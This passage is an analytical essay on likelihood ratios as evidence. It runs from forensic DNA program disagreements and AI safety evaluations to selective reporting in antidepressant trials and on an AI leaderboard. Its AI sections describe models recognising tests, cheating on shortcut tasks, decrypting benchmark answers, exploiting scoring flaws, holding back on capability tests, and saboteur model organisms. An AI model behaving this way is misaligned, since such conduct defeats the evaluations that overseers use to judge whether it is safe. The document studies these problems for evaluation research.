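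The false-positive rate is also hard to measure. When Thompson, Taroni and Aitken wrote, commentators generally put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Laboratories' routine tests of their analysts were a poor guide, because the analysts usually knew they were being tested and the samples could be easier than those in real cases. A study for the US government estimated that two blind tests a year at each of the country's 150 DNA laboratories would cost between $450,000 and $3 million. Its directors recommended trying cheaper options first, such as outside audits.

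An overall error rate may also be wrong for a particular case. Database searches, for example, compare samples that laboratories often process at different times and places, which makes a swap less likely.

Taroni and Aitken later co-wrote articles that Lund and Iyer cite as promoting the hybrid equation. But the evidence in the 2003 formula is the laboratory's report of a match, not the DNA itself, so the formula gives the recipient's likelihood ratio.

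The same limit applies to a safety evaluation. Suppose an acceptable AI model is certain to pass a developer's test and an unacceptable one has a 5% chance of passing, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 20. If there is also a 5% chance that faulty software would record an unacceptable model's failure as a pass, the ratio drops to 1 / (0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95), or about 10.

### One plastic bag, two programs

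In a Californian drug possession case, two computer programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, assessed the same DNA and gave likelihood ratios that differed by a factor of at least 50,000. The defence had asked for DNA tests on the drug packaging, and one plastic bag carried a faint mixture that seemed to come from two people. Each program compared the proposition that the defendant had contributed to the mixture with the proposition that he had not.

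The results from both STRmix and TrueAllele favoured non-contribution. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) reports that STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24, while TrueAllele gave ratios between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the comparison population.

Thompson had advised the prosecution, which asked the court to exclude the DNA evidence. The judge held a hearing but never ruled. According to TrueAllele's developers, the prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge because of the DNA evidence, and the defendant pleaded guilty to a lesser one in 2023, so no jury had to choose between the two numbers.

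Suppose a juror had faced that choice, and other evidence had put the odds at 1,000 to 1 that the defendant's DNA was on the bag. With STRmix's ratio, the hybrid equation lowers those odds to 1,000 / 24, or about 42 to 1. With TrueAllele's lower figure, it lowers them to 1 to 1,200, so the same juror would be nearly certain that the defendant's DNA was not on the bag.

As in *Adams*, the hybrid equation has no rule for choosing between the two ratios. Multiplying by both would count the same DNA twice. Averaging doesn't work either, because the result depends on which proposition is in the numerator. The two ratios for non-contribution, 24 and 1.2 million, average about 600,000. Written as ratios for contribution, the same results are 1/24 and 1/1,200,000, which average about 1/48, or 48 in favor of non-contribution.

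### Why the programs disagreed

Thompson traced the gap to differences in the programs' assumptions and the data they used, and to an improvised rule in TrueAllele for some parts of the profile. The developers of both programs replied that the gap came mainly from the data. A DNA machine shows genetic variants as peaks, and when there is little DNA, a low peak may be a real variant or noise. The laboratory had set STRmix to ignore peaks below 40 units, which left it with 24 peaks, while TrueAllele used 210.

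The two teams also ran STRmix again with different settings. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues, who include one of STRmix's developers, gave their results in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023). TrueAllele's inventor and two co-authors gave theirs in Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024), a *Commentary on* Thompson's article. These are the STRmix ratios for non-contribution:

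| Lowest peak counted | Assumed number of people | Ratio | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 units | 2 | 3.35 | Perlin, Butt and Wilson |
| 40 units | 2 | 24 | Original laboratory |
| 25 units | 2 | 125,000 | Kalafut and colleagues |
| 25 units | 3 | 20 | Kalafut and colleagues |
| 20 units | 2 | 30.5 million | Perlin, Butt and Wilson |
| 10 units | 2 | 4.8 million | Perlin, Butt and Wilson |
| 10 units | 3 | 4 | Kalafut and colleagues |

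Perlin, Butt and Wilson conclude that the results differ because the data differ, and that more data gives more information. The first conclusion is plausible, since STRmix came close to TrueAllele's figure when it used more peaks. But the second doesn't fit all their results, because lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 units added 16 peaks and the ratio fell from 30.5 million to 4.8 million.

Kalafut and colleagues are more cautious. They say a lower threshold can let in noise, so the programs' closer agreement doesn't show that the new numbers are right. They also argue that the original results were consistent, because both supported excluding the defendant. Agreement on direction would be enough for someone who needed only that, but the juror with prior odds of 1,000 to 1 would also need to know how strong the evidence was.

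The assumed number of people matters as much as the threshold. At a threshold of 10 units, STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 4.8 million assuming two people and 4 assuming three. Kalafut and colleagues saw no sign of a third person and thought that adding one would only weaken the evidence artificially. But at 25 units, even a 1% probability of a third contributor, assigned after seeing the profile, would reduce the ratio from 125,000 to about 2,000 under one of the methods they describe.

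Thompson wanted analysts to repeat such calculations with different thresholds and report any large differences. Kalafut and colleagues objected that a court could end up with a dozen numbers and no way to choose between them, and that analysts might pick the one they liked. Laboratories set the threshold in advance partly to prevent this.

Kalafut and colleagues have the stronger argument for a recipient who follows Morris. A laboratory that always uses the same procedure can build up a record of its results, which the recipient can use to weigh the next one, but a special calculation for one case has no such record. Thompson is right, though, that the record must come from samples very like the one in the case, since results for plentiful DNA are of little use in judging a faint mixture on a plastic bag.

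The two sides largely agree on the value of testing. Kalafut and colleagues borrow an analogy from Berger, in which two forecasters disagree about tomorrow's weather. Their disagreement alone helps little in predicting the weather, but it is useful to learn that one has been right on 90% of the last 1,000 days and the other on 50%. In 2017 a group of presidential science advisers gave American judges similar advice, recommending that they check whether published tests of a DNA program cover the kind of sample in question, as Thompson recounts in a reply to TrueAllele's developers, *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin* (2023).

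A juror would need test results for the two programs together. Suppose a laboratory ran both on faint two-person mixtures from known people. In this invented example, STRmix gives a ratio near 24 and TrueAllele gives one above a million, and this pair of results occurs for 200 of 1,000 non-contributors and 2 of 1,000 contributors. Together, the two reports then favour non-contribution by a factor of about 100, though this figure is rough because it rests on only two contributors.

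Mistakes in handling samples would also limit this ratio. If the laboratory mixed up samples once in 1,000 cases, and a mix-up always made a contributor look like a non-contributor, no program's report could justify a ratio above 1,000. Perlin, Butt and Wilson give TrueAllele's error rate for this exclusion as 1 in 222 million. They calculate that rate from the program's own distribution of possible ratios. Measuring a rate that low by counting errors would take hundreds of millions of tests.

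Even a correct likelihood ratio would concern only whose DNA was on the bag. Kalafut and colleagues had doubts about how the bag was stored and handled, so they thought that knowing whose DNA was on it would reveal little about what the defendant had done.

A regulator could face the same problem if a developer reported a likelihood ratio of 20 for a model and an outside evaluator, using the same test results, reported 2. To weigh the two reports, the regulator would need to know how often each of them gives such figures for acceptable and unacceptable models, but there are few AI models for which anyone knows the right answer.

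## A clean safety test of a model that may recognise the test

The likelihood ratio of 20 in the earlier examples was hypothetical. Developers describe their tests in system cards, which they publish when they release a model, and some also issue longer risk reports. In recent cards and reports, OpenAI and Anthropic give pass rates, thresholds and written verdicts. A regulator that wants a likelihood ratio has to work one out from those results.

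### Pass rates and verdicts

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives many results as percentages, some with 95% confidence intervals. In one test of indirect prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in outside content to take control of the model, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Other results are comparisons, such as the finding that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also judged that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

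None of these results is a likelihood ratio. To turn 99.79% into one, somebody would have to estimate how often a model with acceptable risk would score that well, and how often a model with unacceptable risk would. The regulator can't infer the rate of harm in ordinary use from such scores either. OpenAI built one set of test conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates on that set don't represent average traffic.

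Verdicts in words are even harder to convert. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. (A misaligned model acts on aims its developer did not intend.) The verdicts from four supporting arguments are weaker, from "somewhat unlikely" to "unlikely". Their combined strength depends on whether they could all fail for the same reason, as two DNA tests of one contaminated sample could.

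"Very unlikely" is also closer to posterior odds than to a likelihood ratio, because it already includes the developer's own starting view. If a regulator put a number on it and multiplied its own prior odds by that number, it would double-count any evidence that it and the developer had in common.

A change of verdict is a little more informative. In that August 2026 risk report, Anthropic also raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It repeated the new assessment in its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, explaining that Anthropic had become less certain after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. If "very low" meant 1 in 1,000 and "low" meant 1 in 100, the incidents would have a likelihood ratio of about 10 in favour of unacceptable risk; if they meant 1 in 50 and 1 in 25, the ratio would be about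 2. These probabilities are invented, and Anthropic's words are compatible with both pairs.

Thresholds create a similar problem when nobody outside the company knows where they are set. In a biological exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its second threshold for biological and chemical weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Without an answer, a regulator can't estimate how often a dangerous model would receive the same verdict.

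Kaur proposes that developers state the likelihood ratio for each clean test, along with the number of prompts, the number of harmful answers and the assumptions behind the ratio. That would be a large change, because Kaur's preliminary review of nine disclosures from 2023 to 2025 found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful outputs and an exact total.

A regulator that calculates its own likelihood ratio from raw results is not using the hybrid equation. But it may still defer to the developer by adopting the developer's definition of an acceptable harm rate and the assumptions that the prompts were independent and that the model behaved normally.

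### The ratio behind a clean sheet

Suppose an acceptable model gives a harmful answer to a fraction s of test prompts, and an unacceptable one to a larger fraction u. If the n prompts are independent, the probability of no harmful answers at all is (1 − s)ⁿ for the first model and (1 − u)ⁿ for the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio for a clean test:

Likelihood ratio = [(1 − s) / (1 − u)]ⁿ ≈ e^(n(u − s))

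This is Kaur's formula, inverted as before. The approximation works when both rates are small, and the ratio then depends on the number of prompts and the gap between the two rates.

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. With harm rates of 0.5% and 1%, an acceptable model has a 7.4% chance of a clean sheet and an unacceptable one a 0.54% chance, so the ratio is about 13.7. Other harm rates give very different ratios for the same 520 harmless answers:

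| Harm rate if acceptable | Harm rate if unacceptable | Likelihood ratio of a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 186 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 111 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 13.7 |
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| 0.005% | 0.01% | 1.03 |

A developer that compares a nearly harmless model with a fairly harmful one will correctly calculate a high likelihood ratio. But a regulator worried about help with biological weapons might regard one harmful answer in 10,000 as unacceptable, and the clean test would be almost useless to that regulator.

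The choice of rates can decide which side a result favours. Suppose the model gives one harmful answer in 520. If an acceptable model gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time and an unacceptable one 1%, they would give 2.6 and 5.2 on average, so the result favours "acceptable" by a factor of nearly 7. If both rates are ten times lower, the same result favours "unacceptable" by a factor of about 1.5.

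More prompts help, but testing for rare harms takes a great many. If the acceptable rate of harmful answers is half the unacceptable one, a likelihood ratio of 10 takes 458 harmless answers when the unacceptable rate is 1%, and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Kaur also considers a regulator that starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator should require a ratio of 100, which takes 915 harmless answers when the unacceptable rate is 1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

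All these figures assume independent prompts, but test designers often write many variations on a few templates. A model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others, so each extra variation adds less evidence than an independent prompt would. Kaur adjusts for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ measures how closely the answers to prompts from the same template agree. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of only 0.1, the 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones. The ratio of 13.7 then falls to roughly 2.2, although Kaur describes the adjustment as a first approximation.

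Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows why a regulator would struggle to make the correction. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. But it sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. That is the figure that matters to users, because they receive individual responses.

### When the model behaves better because it is a test

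An AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated, whereas a fingerprint doesn't change when an examiner looks at it.

Suppose, as an illustration, that acceptable and unacceptable models both recognise the test 30% of the time, and that a model which recognises the test behaves perfectly throughout. A clean sheet can now come about in two ways. With a for the probability of recognition, the formula becomes:

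Likelihood ratio = [a + (1 − a)(1 − s)ⁿ] / [a + (1 − a)(1 − u)ⁿ]

For 520 prompts and harm rates of 0.5% and 1%, the likelihood ratio is 0.3517 / 0.3038, or about 1.16. A regulator that began with even odds should now end at a 54% probability of acceptable risk, instead of the 93% it would have reached with the ratio of 13.7.

The ratio falls so far because either kind of model would be unlikely to produce a clean result unless it had recognised the test. The clean result is therefore mainly evidence that the model recognised the test. For the regulator with even odds, it raises the probability of recognition from 30% to about 92%.

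Adding prompts makes this worse. At these rates the ratio peaks at about 1.4, at around 200 prompts. By 2,100 it is almost 1, since neither kind of model would get through so many prompts without a harmful answer unless it knew it was being tested. Even if acceptable models never gave harmful answers, the ratio could not exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The chance of a laboratory error limits the value of a DNA match in the same way.

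The illustration depends on three assumptions, and changing any of them can change the answer a lot. One is that a model recognises either the whole test or none of it. If it instead had a 30% chance of recognising each prompt separately, the other 70% of prompts would still be informative and the ratio would be about 6.2.

In the illustration, both kinds of model also recognise the test equally often. But more capable models may be both more dangerous and better at spotting tests. If unacceptable models recognised the test 30% of the time and acceptable ones only 10%, the ratio would be 0.55, and a clean result would favour "unacceptable" by a factor of about 1.8.

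Perfect behaviour is the most extreme assumption. A model that recognises a test might behave only slightly better, or exactly as it would have anyway. Keeping everything else in the illustration the same, the ratio depends on how far recognition reduces the harm rate:

| Harm rate when the model recognises the test | Likelihood ratio of a clean test |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.7 |
| One-fifth lower | 10.6 |
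| Five times lower | 2.1 |
| Zero | 1.16 |

So a regulator needs to know how often the model recognises the test and how much that recognition changes its behaviour. If the change is small, a clean test keeps most of its value as evidence.

### What developers and outsiders have measured

Developers have published more about how often models recognise tests than about how recognition affects their behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the figures in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for test recognition. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected recognition to a concrete choice or action.

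Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The method's main advantage is that it can detect recognition the model never puts into words. But the 43% can't simply replace the 30% in the illustration, because it is a share of audit transcripts, many of which may be nothing like a list of harmful requests. A choice shaped by recognition also isn't necessarily a better one. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

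*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside experiment that tried to measure the effect directly. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, worked on a task that offered an illegitimate shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

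A fall from 34% to 7% is nearly fivefold. If recognition had the same effect on harmful answers, the ratio in the illustration would be about 2. But this was one task, chosen because the model was known to cheat on it, and peralice calls the findings "very tentative". The experiment shows that Fable 5.2 can behave much better when it is told about a test, but being told is different from working it out, and the experiment doesn't show how often the model does that unaided.

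A second result from the same work is more worrying for anyone relying on pass rates. On a benchmark of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, around a third of the rate for Opus 5.5. But it also exploited a flaw in the scoring system of an ordinary programming task. Peralice had the impression that the two models lied, overclaimed and took advantage of weak scoring about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 had mainly become better at avoiding the recognisable traps.

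Developers also have evidence in their favour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model said it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use, but that this had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. If "modest" means about a one-fifth reduction in harm, a clean test would lose little of its value.

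Anthropic has also tried suppressing recognition by altering a model's internal activity during a test. A model that behaves well only because it has recognised the test should then behave worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did behave worse. With a later Claude model, the same kind of intervention made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on how often it misbehaved.

This is the best available evidence that good test results can be valid even when a model recognises the test, because the experiment changes recognition while keeping the test the same. However, the intervention made the later model mention being tested less often but did not stop it entirely, and a model might stop mentioning a test while still acting on the belief that it is in one. The results also differed between the two models, so a regulator would want the experiment repeated for each new model.

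The same caution applies whenever testers look only for recognition that a model expresses. OpenAI counts cases in which Astra's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and acknowledges that this captures only what the model writes down. It also found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this reasoning. In a study of misbehaviour in simulated settings, Anthropic picked its main examples from transcripts in which the model did not mention a test, but warned that this was "far from enough" to rule out subtler recognition.

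Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that, in some cases, Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. This made it look more capable than it was. In a test for dangerous abilities, a low score is reassuring, and a model that recognised the test could get one by holding back. Recognition can therefore make a score too high or too low, depending on the test and on what the model does with its knowledge.

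Anthropic chose not to publish some of its test results for Claude Haiku 4.5 in full because it thought the model's recognition of the tests had made the results too unreliable. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation. The tests used three kinds of extreme scenario, in which the model could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model often said that it was being tested. Because the scenarios were so similar, Anthropic assumed that the model had usually recognised them even when it didn't say so, and did not trust the results to represent real behaviour. Anthropic was in effect treating a clean result as having a likelihood ratio close to 1.

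The outside evaluator METR raised the same doubt about tests that Anthropic did rely on. In its review of the company's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, its main disagreement was over whether the alignment assessment was sensitive enough to detect problems. METR thought the model's recognition of the tests might have weakened the results, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. That is reasonable if other evidence supports the conclusion, but a clean assessment should count for less.

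### Too few models with known answers

A regulator could avoid most of this modelling if it had validation data like those from the fingerprint study. For AI, that would mean a large set of models known to be acceptable or unacceptable, with the test results for each. The regulator could then count how often each kind passed, and those counts would already include the effects of recognition.

Nobody has such a collection. Developers release only a few major models a year, and passing a test doesn't establish that a model is acceptable. Years of use without a serious incident would help, but by then the model would probably be obsolete. Incidents can show that a model was unacceptable, but only if somebody notices them and traces them to the model.

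Developers can create unacceptable models on purpose, which researchers call "model organisms" by analogy with biologists' mice and fruit flies. Anthropic included exercises with them in its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Alignment Science Blog* lists a January 2026 study in which the company trained models to sabotage it openly and tested whether its pre-release audits would catch them, which, according to the study's title, they can.

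Kaur regards a model of this kind as essential for interpreting a clean test. Suppose testers make a sustained attempt to get harmful output from a model. If such attempts succeed against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 in favour of "acceptable". If they succeed against 90% and 85%, the ratio is only 0.15 / 0.1 = 1.5. Developers can measure the success rate against unacceptable models only on models they know to be dangerous. Kaur says that they routinely build such models but almost never report the rate. The rate against acceptable models is even harder to establish, because it requires models known to be acceptable.

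The fingerprint calculation gives a rough idea of how many models a regulator would need. Suppose a model can either pass or fail an audit, and the regulator, like Alice, adds one imaginary result to each outcome. If 19 acceptable models pass and 19 unacceptable ones fail, the regulator's likelihood ratio for a pass is (20/21) / (1/21), or 20. If one of the unacceptable models passes instead, the ratio falls to 10.

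To get nineteen models of each kind, a developer could train all the saboteurs from one starting model, but they would resemble each other much as prompts from a single template do. If the audit catches one because of a habit they all share, it will catch the rest too, so the other 18 will add little evidence.

The saboteurs might also be easier to catch than a model that became misaligned by accident. A model trained to sabotage its developer openly will do so openly, whereas the regulator may be more worried about one that misbehaves only when it is confident nobody will find out. Training models to conceal their aims would make the test harder, but the developer would still choose how they do so. Kaur adds that if the model under evaluation reacts to tests and the deliberately dangerous one does not, the measured success rate will make the test look better than it is.

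Suppose acceptable models always pass an audit, and the audit catches 95% of the saboteurs that a developer has built. A pass then appears to have a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.05 = 20. If the same audit would catch only half of the models that became misaligned by accident, the true ratio for those models is 1 / 0.5 = 2. Testing more saboteurs of the same kind would make the 95% estimate more precise, but the regulator still would not know whether to use 20 or 2.

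## Reporting only the favourable tests: antidepressant trials and an AI leaderboard

A regulator that knows how much weight to give one test can still be misled if it doesn't know how many tests the developer ran. Selective reporting means choosing which tests to run or disclose based on their expected or actual results. Some of the clearest measurements of it come from medicine, because drug companies must report trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) even if they never publish them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on twelve approved antidepressants with the published journal articles.

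The files covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. The FDA called a trial positive if the drug beat a placebo on the measure the company had chosen in advance. "Questionable" trials included those that missed this measure but did well on several others.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
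| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful. In the FDA's files, only 38 of 74 trials (51%) were successful. Eleven articles presented a trial as a success although it had failed on its main measure. They highlighted another result instead, and nine omitted the main measure entirely.

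The drugs still worked better than a placebo on average, but by less than the journals suggested. In the FDA's data the average benefit was 0.31 standard deviations, and in the journals it was 0.41, about a third higher. For individual drugs the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or editors had turned them down.

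Journals reported positive results for 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA had judged positive, and for 11 of the 36 others. A published success therefore had a likelihood ratio of only (37/38) / (11/36), or about 3.2, in favour of the FDA having judged the trial positive. Non-publication was much stronger evidence in the other direction, since 1 of the 38 positive trials and 22 of the 36 others went unpublished, a ratio of about 1/23. But few readers could have used that ratio, because they would have had to know that the unpublished trial existed.

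Reporting later improved. In a follow-up with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published as negative, six were not published, and two appeared only in an article that pooled them and emphasised a favourable result from a different method of analysis. The share of unsuccessful trials reported honestly had risen from about one in ten to nearly half, and the inflation in the average benefit had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. When Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the inflation disappeared.

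By the same calculation as before, a published success among the newer trials had a likelihood ratio of 7.5, though this rests on two misleading cases. In 2005, medical journals had begun to require researchers to register trials in advance, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think these changes probably helped, but lawsuits and bad publicity may have helped too. Enforcement of the law was lax, and more than $5 billion in accrued fines went uncollected.

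### What the drug regulator has

The FDA was not misled as doctors were, because it receives a company's plan for each trial before the trial begins. The company therefore can't later hide the trial from the agency or swap the main measure for one that came out better. When the company applies for approval, it has to report the results using the methods in the plan. It also hands over the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians analyse themselves.

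A regulator in this position hardly needs the hybrid equation, because it can work out its own likelihood ratio from the data and knows which results to expect. It can also decide favourably despite bad results, as it did when it approved all twelve of the older drugs while holding the unsuccessful trials in its files.

*Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a nonbinding FDA draft on trials whose main analysis uses Bayes' rule, has the company propose the prior and justify it in the trial plan. It also advises companies to allow time to reach agreement with the FDA. The company therefore supplies both the prior and the statistical model, and the FDA examines both before any results come in, rather than simply applying its own prior odds to the company's evidence.

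This avoids the main fault of the hybrid equation, because the prior and the likelihood come from one analysis and rest on the same background information. But it tempts companies to argue for a high prior. Suppose a drug counts as a success if the posterior probability that it works is at least 98%, or odds of 49 to 1. A company that starts from even odds needs a likelihood ratio of 49 from its trial, but one that persuades the FDA to start from 10 to 1 needs only 4.9.

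Selective reporting can also bias the prior, if a company bases it on the most favourable earlier studies. The draft therefore asks companies to evaluate all the relevant evidence, including any that gives reason for scepticism, and to explain how they avoided picking favourable studies. They should also show how the conclusion changes under other reasonable priors. The draft warns that in a children's trial, a prior that gives full weight to successful adult trials could meet the criterion for success before any child had enrolled.

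Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (2026), welcome the draft but share the worry about optimistic priors. The worry matters more because the FDA would no longer insist on its usual limit on false positives when a prior draws on outside information. They propose that companies state the prior clearly and that reviewers be able to see how much it affects the result. They say the model of the data needs as much scrutiny as the prior, which is close to Lund and Iyer's complaint about experts' ratios. They also note that the draft is written for companies and ask what part Bayesian methods should play in the FDA's own decisions to approve drugs.

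### The best of ten results

Suppose a developer runs n safety evaluations on one model, calculates a calibrated likelihood ratio for each, and reports only the highest, r. The regulator should not multiply its prior odds by r, even though the developer calculated every ratio honestly and correctly and one evaluation did give r.

For r to be the highest result, one evaluation must have given r and the other n − 1 must have given r or less. Let F₁(r) be the chance that a single result is at most r if the model's risk is acceptable, and F₀(r) the same chance if it is unacceptable. If the evaluations are independent under each proposition, and the ratios vary smoothly enough that ties don't matter, then:

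P(highest is r | acceptable) = n × P(single result is r | acceptable) × F₁(r)ⁿ⁻¹

P(highest is r | unacceptable) = n × P(single result is r | unacceptable) × F₀(r)ⁿ⁻¹

(With smoothly varying ratios, these P's are strictly probability densities.) The n in front is there because any of the evaluations could have been the best one, and it cancels when we divide the first line by the second. Calibration means that the two single-result terms divide to give r. That leaves:

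Recipient's likelihood ratio = r × [F₁(r) / F₀(r)]ⁿ⁻¹

Acceptable models tend to get higher ratios than unacceptable ones, so they are less likely to score r or below. The fraction in brackets is therefore less than 1, and each further hidden evaluation multiplies the ratio by that fraction again.

For an example, let the natural logarithm of each ratio follow a bell curve with a variance of 4, centred on +2 for acceptable models and −2 for unacceptable ones. (Ratios with these distributions are calibrated.) A single result is 20 or less for 69.1% of acceptable models and 99.4% of unacceptable ones. If the developer reports a 20 as the best of ten, the regulator's ratio is:

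20 × (0.691 / 0.994)⁹ ≈ 0.76

So an honestly calculated 20 now counts slightly against the model. A regulator that began with even odds and used the hybrid equation would think the risk 95% likely to be acceptable, when it should think so with a probability of 43%. The result depends heavily on the number of evaluations:

| Evaluations run | Regulator's ratio for a best result of 20 | Probability of acceptable risk, from even odds |
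|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 95% |
| 2 | 13.9 | 93% |
| 5 | 4.7 | 82% |
| 9 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 43% |
| 20 | 0.02 | 2% |

A favourable result can become unfavourable when it is the best of ten attempts. An acceptable model's best likelihood ratio would typically be about 148, and an unacceptable model's about 2.7. A best ratio of 20 is therefore low for an acceptable model and unusually high for an unacceptable one. The best of ten would have to be about 70 for the regulator to treat it as a ratio of 20.

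The regulator's ratio also depends on how the developer words its report. If the developer said only that at least one of its ten evaluations had reached 20, the ratio would be about 16, since this would be true of 97.5% of acceptable models and 6.1% of unacceptable ones. This is much higher than the ratio for a developer that reports 20 as its best result, because "at least one reached 20" leaves open that the best result was well above 20.

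When a test has a highest possible result, that result is still evidence that the model is acceptable even if the developer reports only the best of several attempts, but the evidence is weaker. In the earlier invented evaluation with four possible results, the highest likelihood ratio was 20, and 80% of acceptable models and 4% of unacceptable ones received it. Over ten independent attempts, nearly every acceptable model would get at least one 20, but so would 34% of unacceptable ones. A reported best result of 20 would therefore have a likelihood ratio of only about 3.

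A regulator will often not know how many evaluations the developer ran. Suppose, in the bell-curve example, it thinks the developer is equally likely to have run one evaluation or to have run ten and reported the best. Its ratio for a reported 20 is then only about 2.6, much closer to the 0.76 for the best of ten than to the 20 for a single evaluation. An unacceptable model rarely gets a 20 from a single evaluation, so if it has one, the developer probably made several attempts.

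Running many evaluations does no harm if the developer names one in advance and reports it whatever the result. The regulator can then multiply its prior odds by the full 20, even if the developer ran nine other evaluations and withheld the results. Running ten also does no harm if the regulator sees all the results, because it can multiply the ten likelihood ratios together, or account for any dependence between them.

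Selection also has less effect when the evaluations are dependent. If all ten were near copies, the best result would be hardly better than the rest, and a likelihood ratio of 20 would still be worth nearly 20. The 0.76 figure assumes ten independent attempts, so it overcorrects for a developer that ran ten variations on one test.

### Private variants on an AI leaderboard

AI companies have selected results in this way on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors type in a request and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could enter many unreleased versions of a model, look at the scores and publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google between January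 and March 2025.

To find out how much this could help, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, a gap that four models from other developers could fit in. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their simulations suggested larger gains, but they report these inconsistently, giving about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

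LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. It said any company could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, under a policy published in March 2024. It also said the scores of the two identical copies were within the margin of error of each other.

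That last reply misses the point, because a company that publishes its best score is taking advantage of the margin of error. The argument about new votes is much better, because a lucky score won't hold up in a fresh test of the same model. Anyone who waits for enough votes after the selection can ignore how many versions the company tested. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena planned to mark its score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score and to limit private versions to perhaps three at a time. Most of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

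LMArena also argued that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is fair, and it makes this case different from the best-of-ten example. A company that tests 27 versions and releases the best one may well release a better model, whereas running 27 tests on one model and publishing the best result does not improve the model.

New votes help only if they concern the model people will actually use. Meta's Llama 4 entry was an experimental version customised to appeal to human voters, so no number of extra votes for it would have measured the public version. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced.

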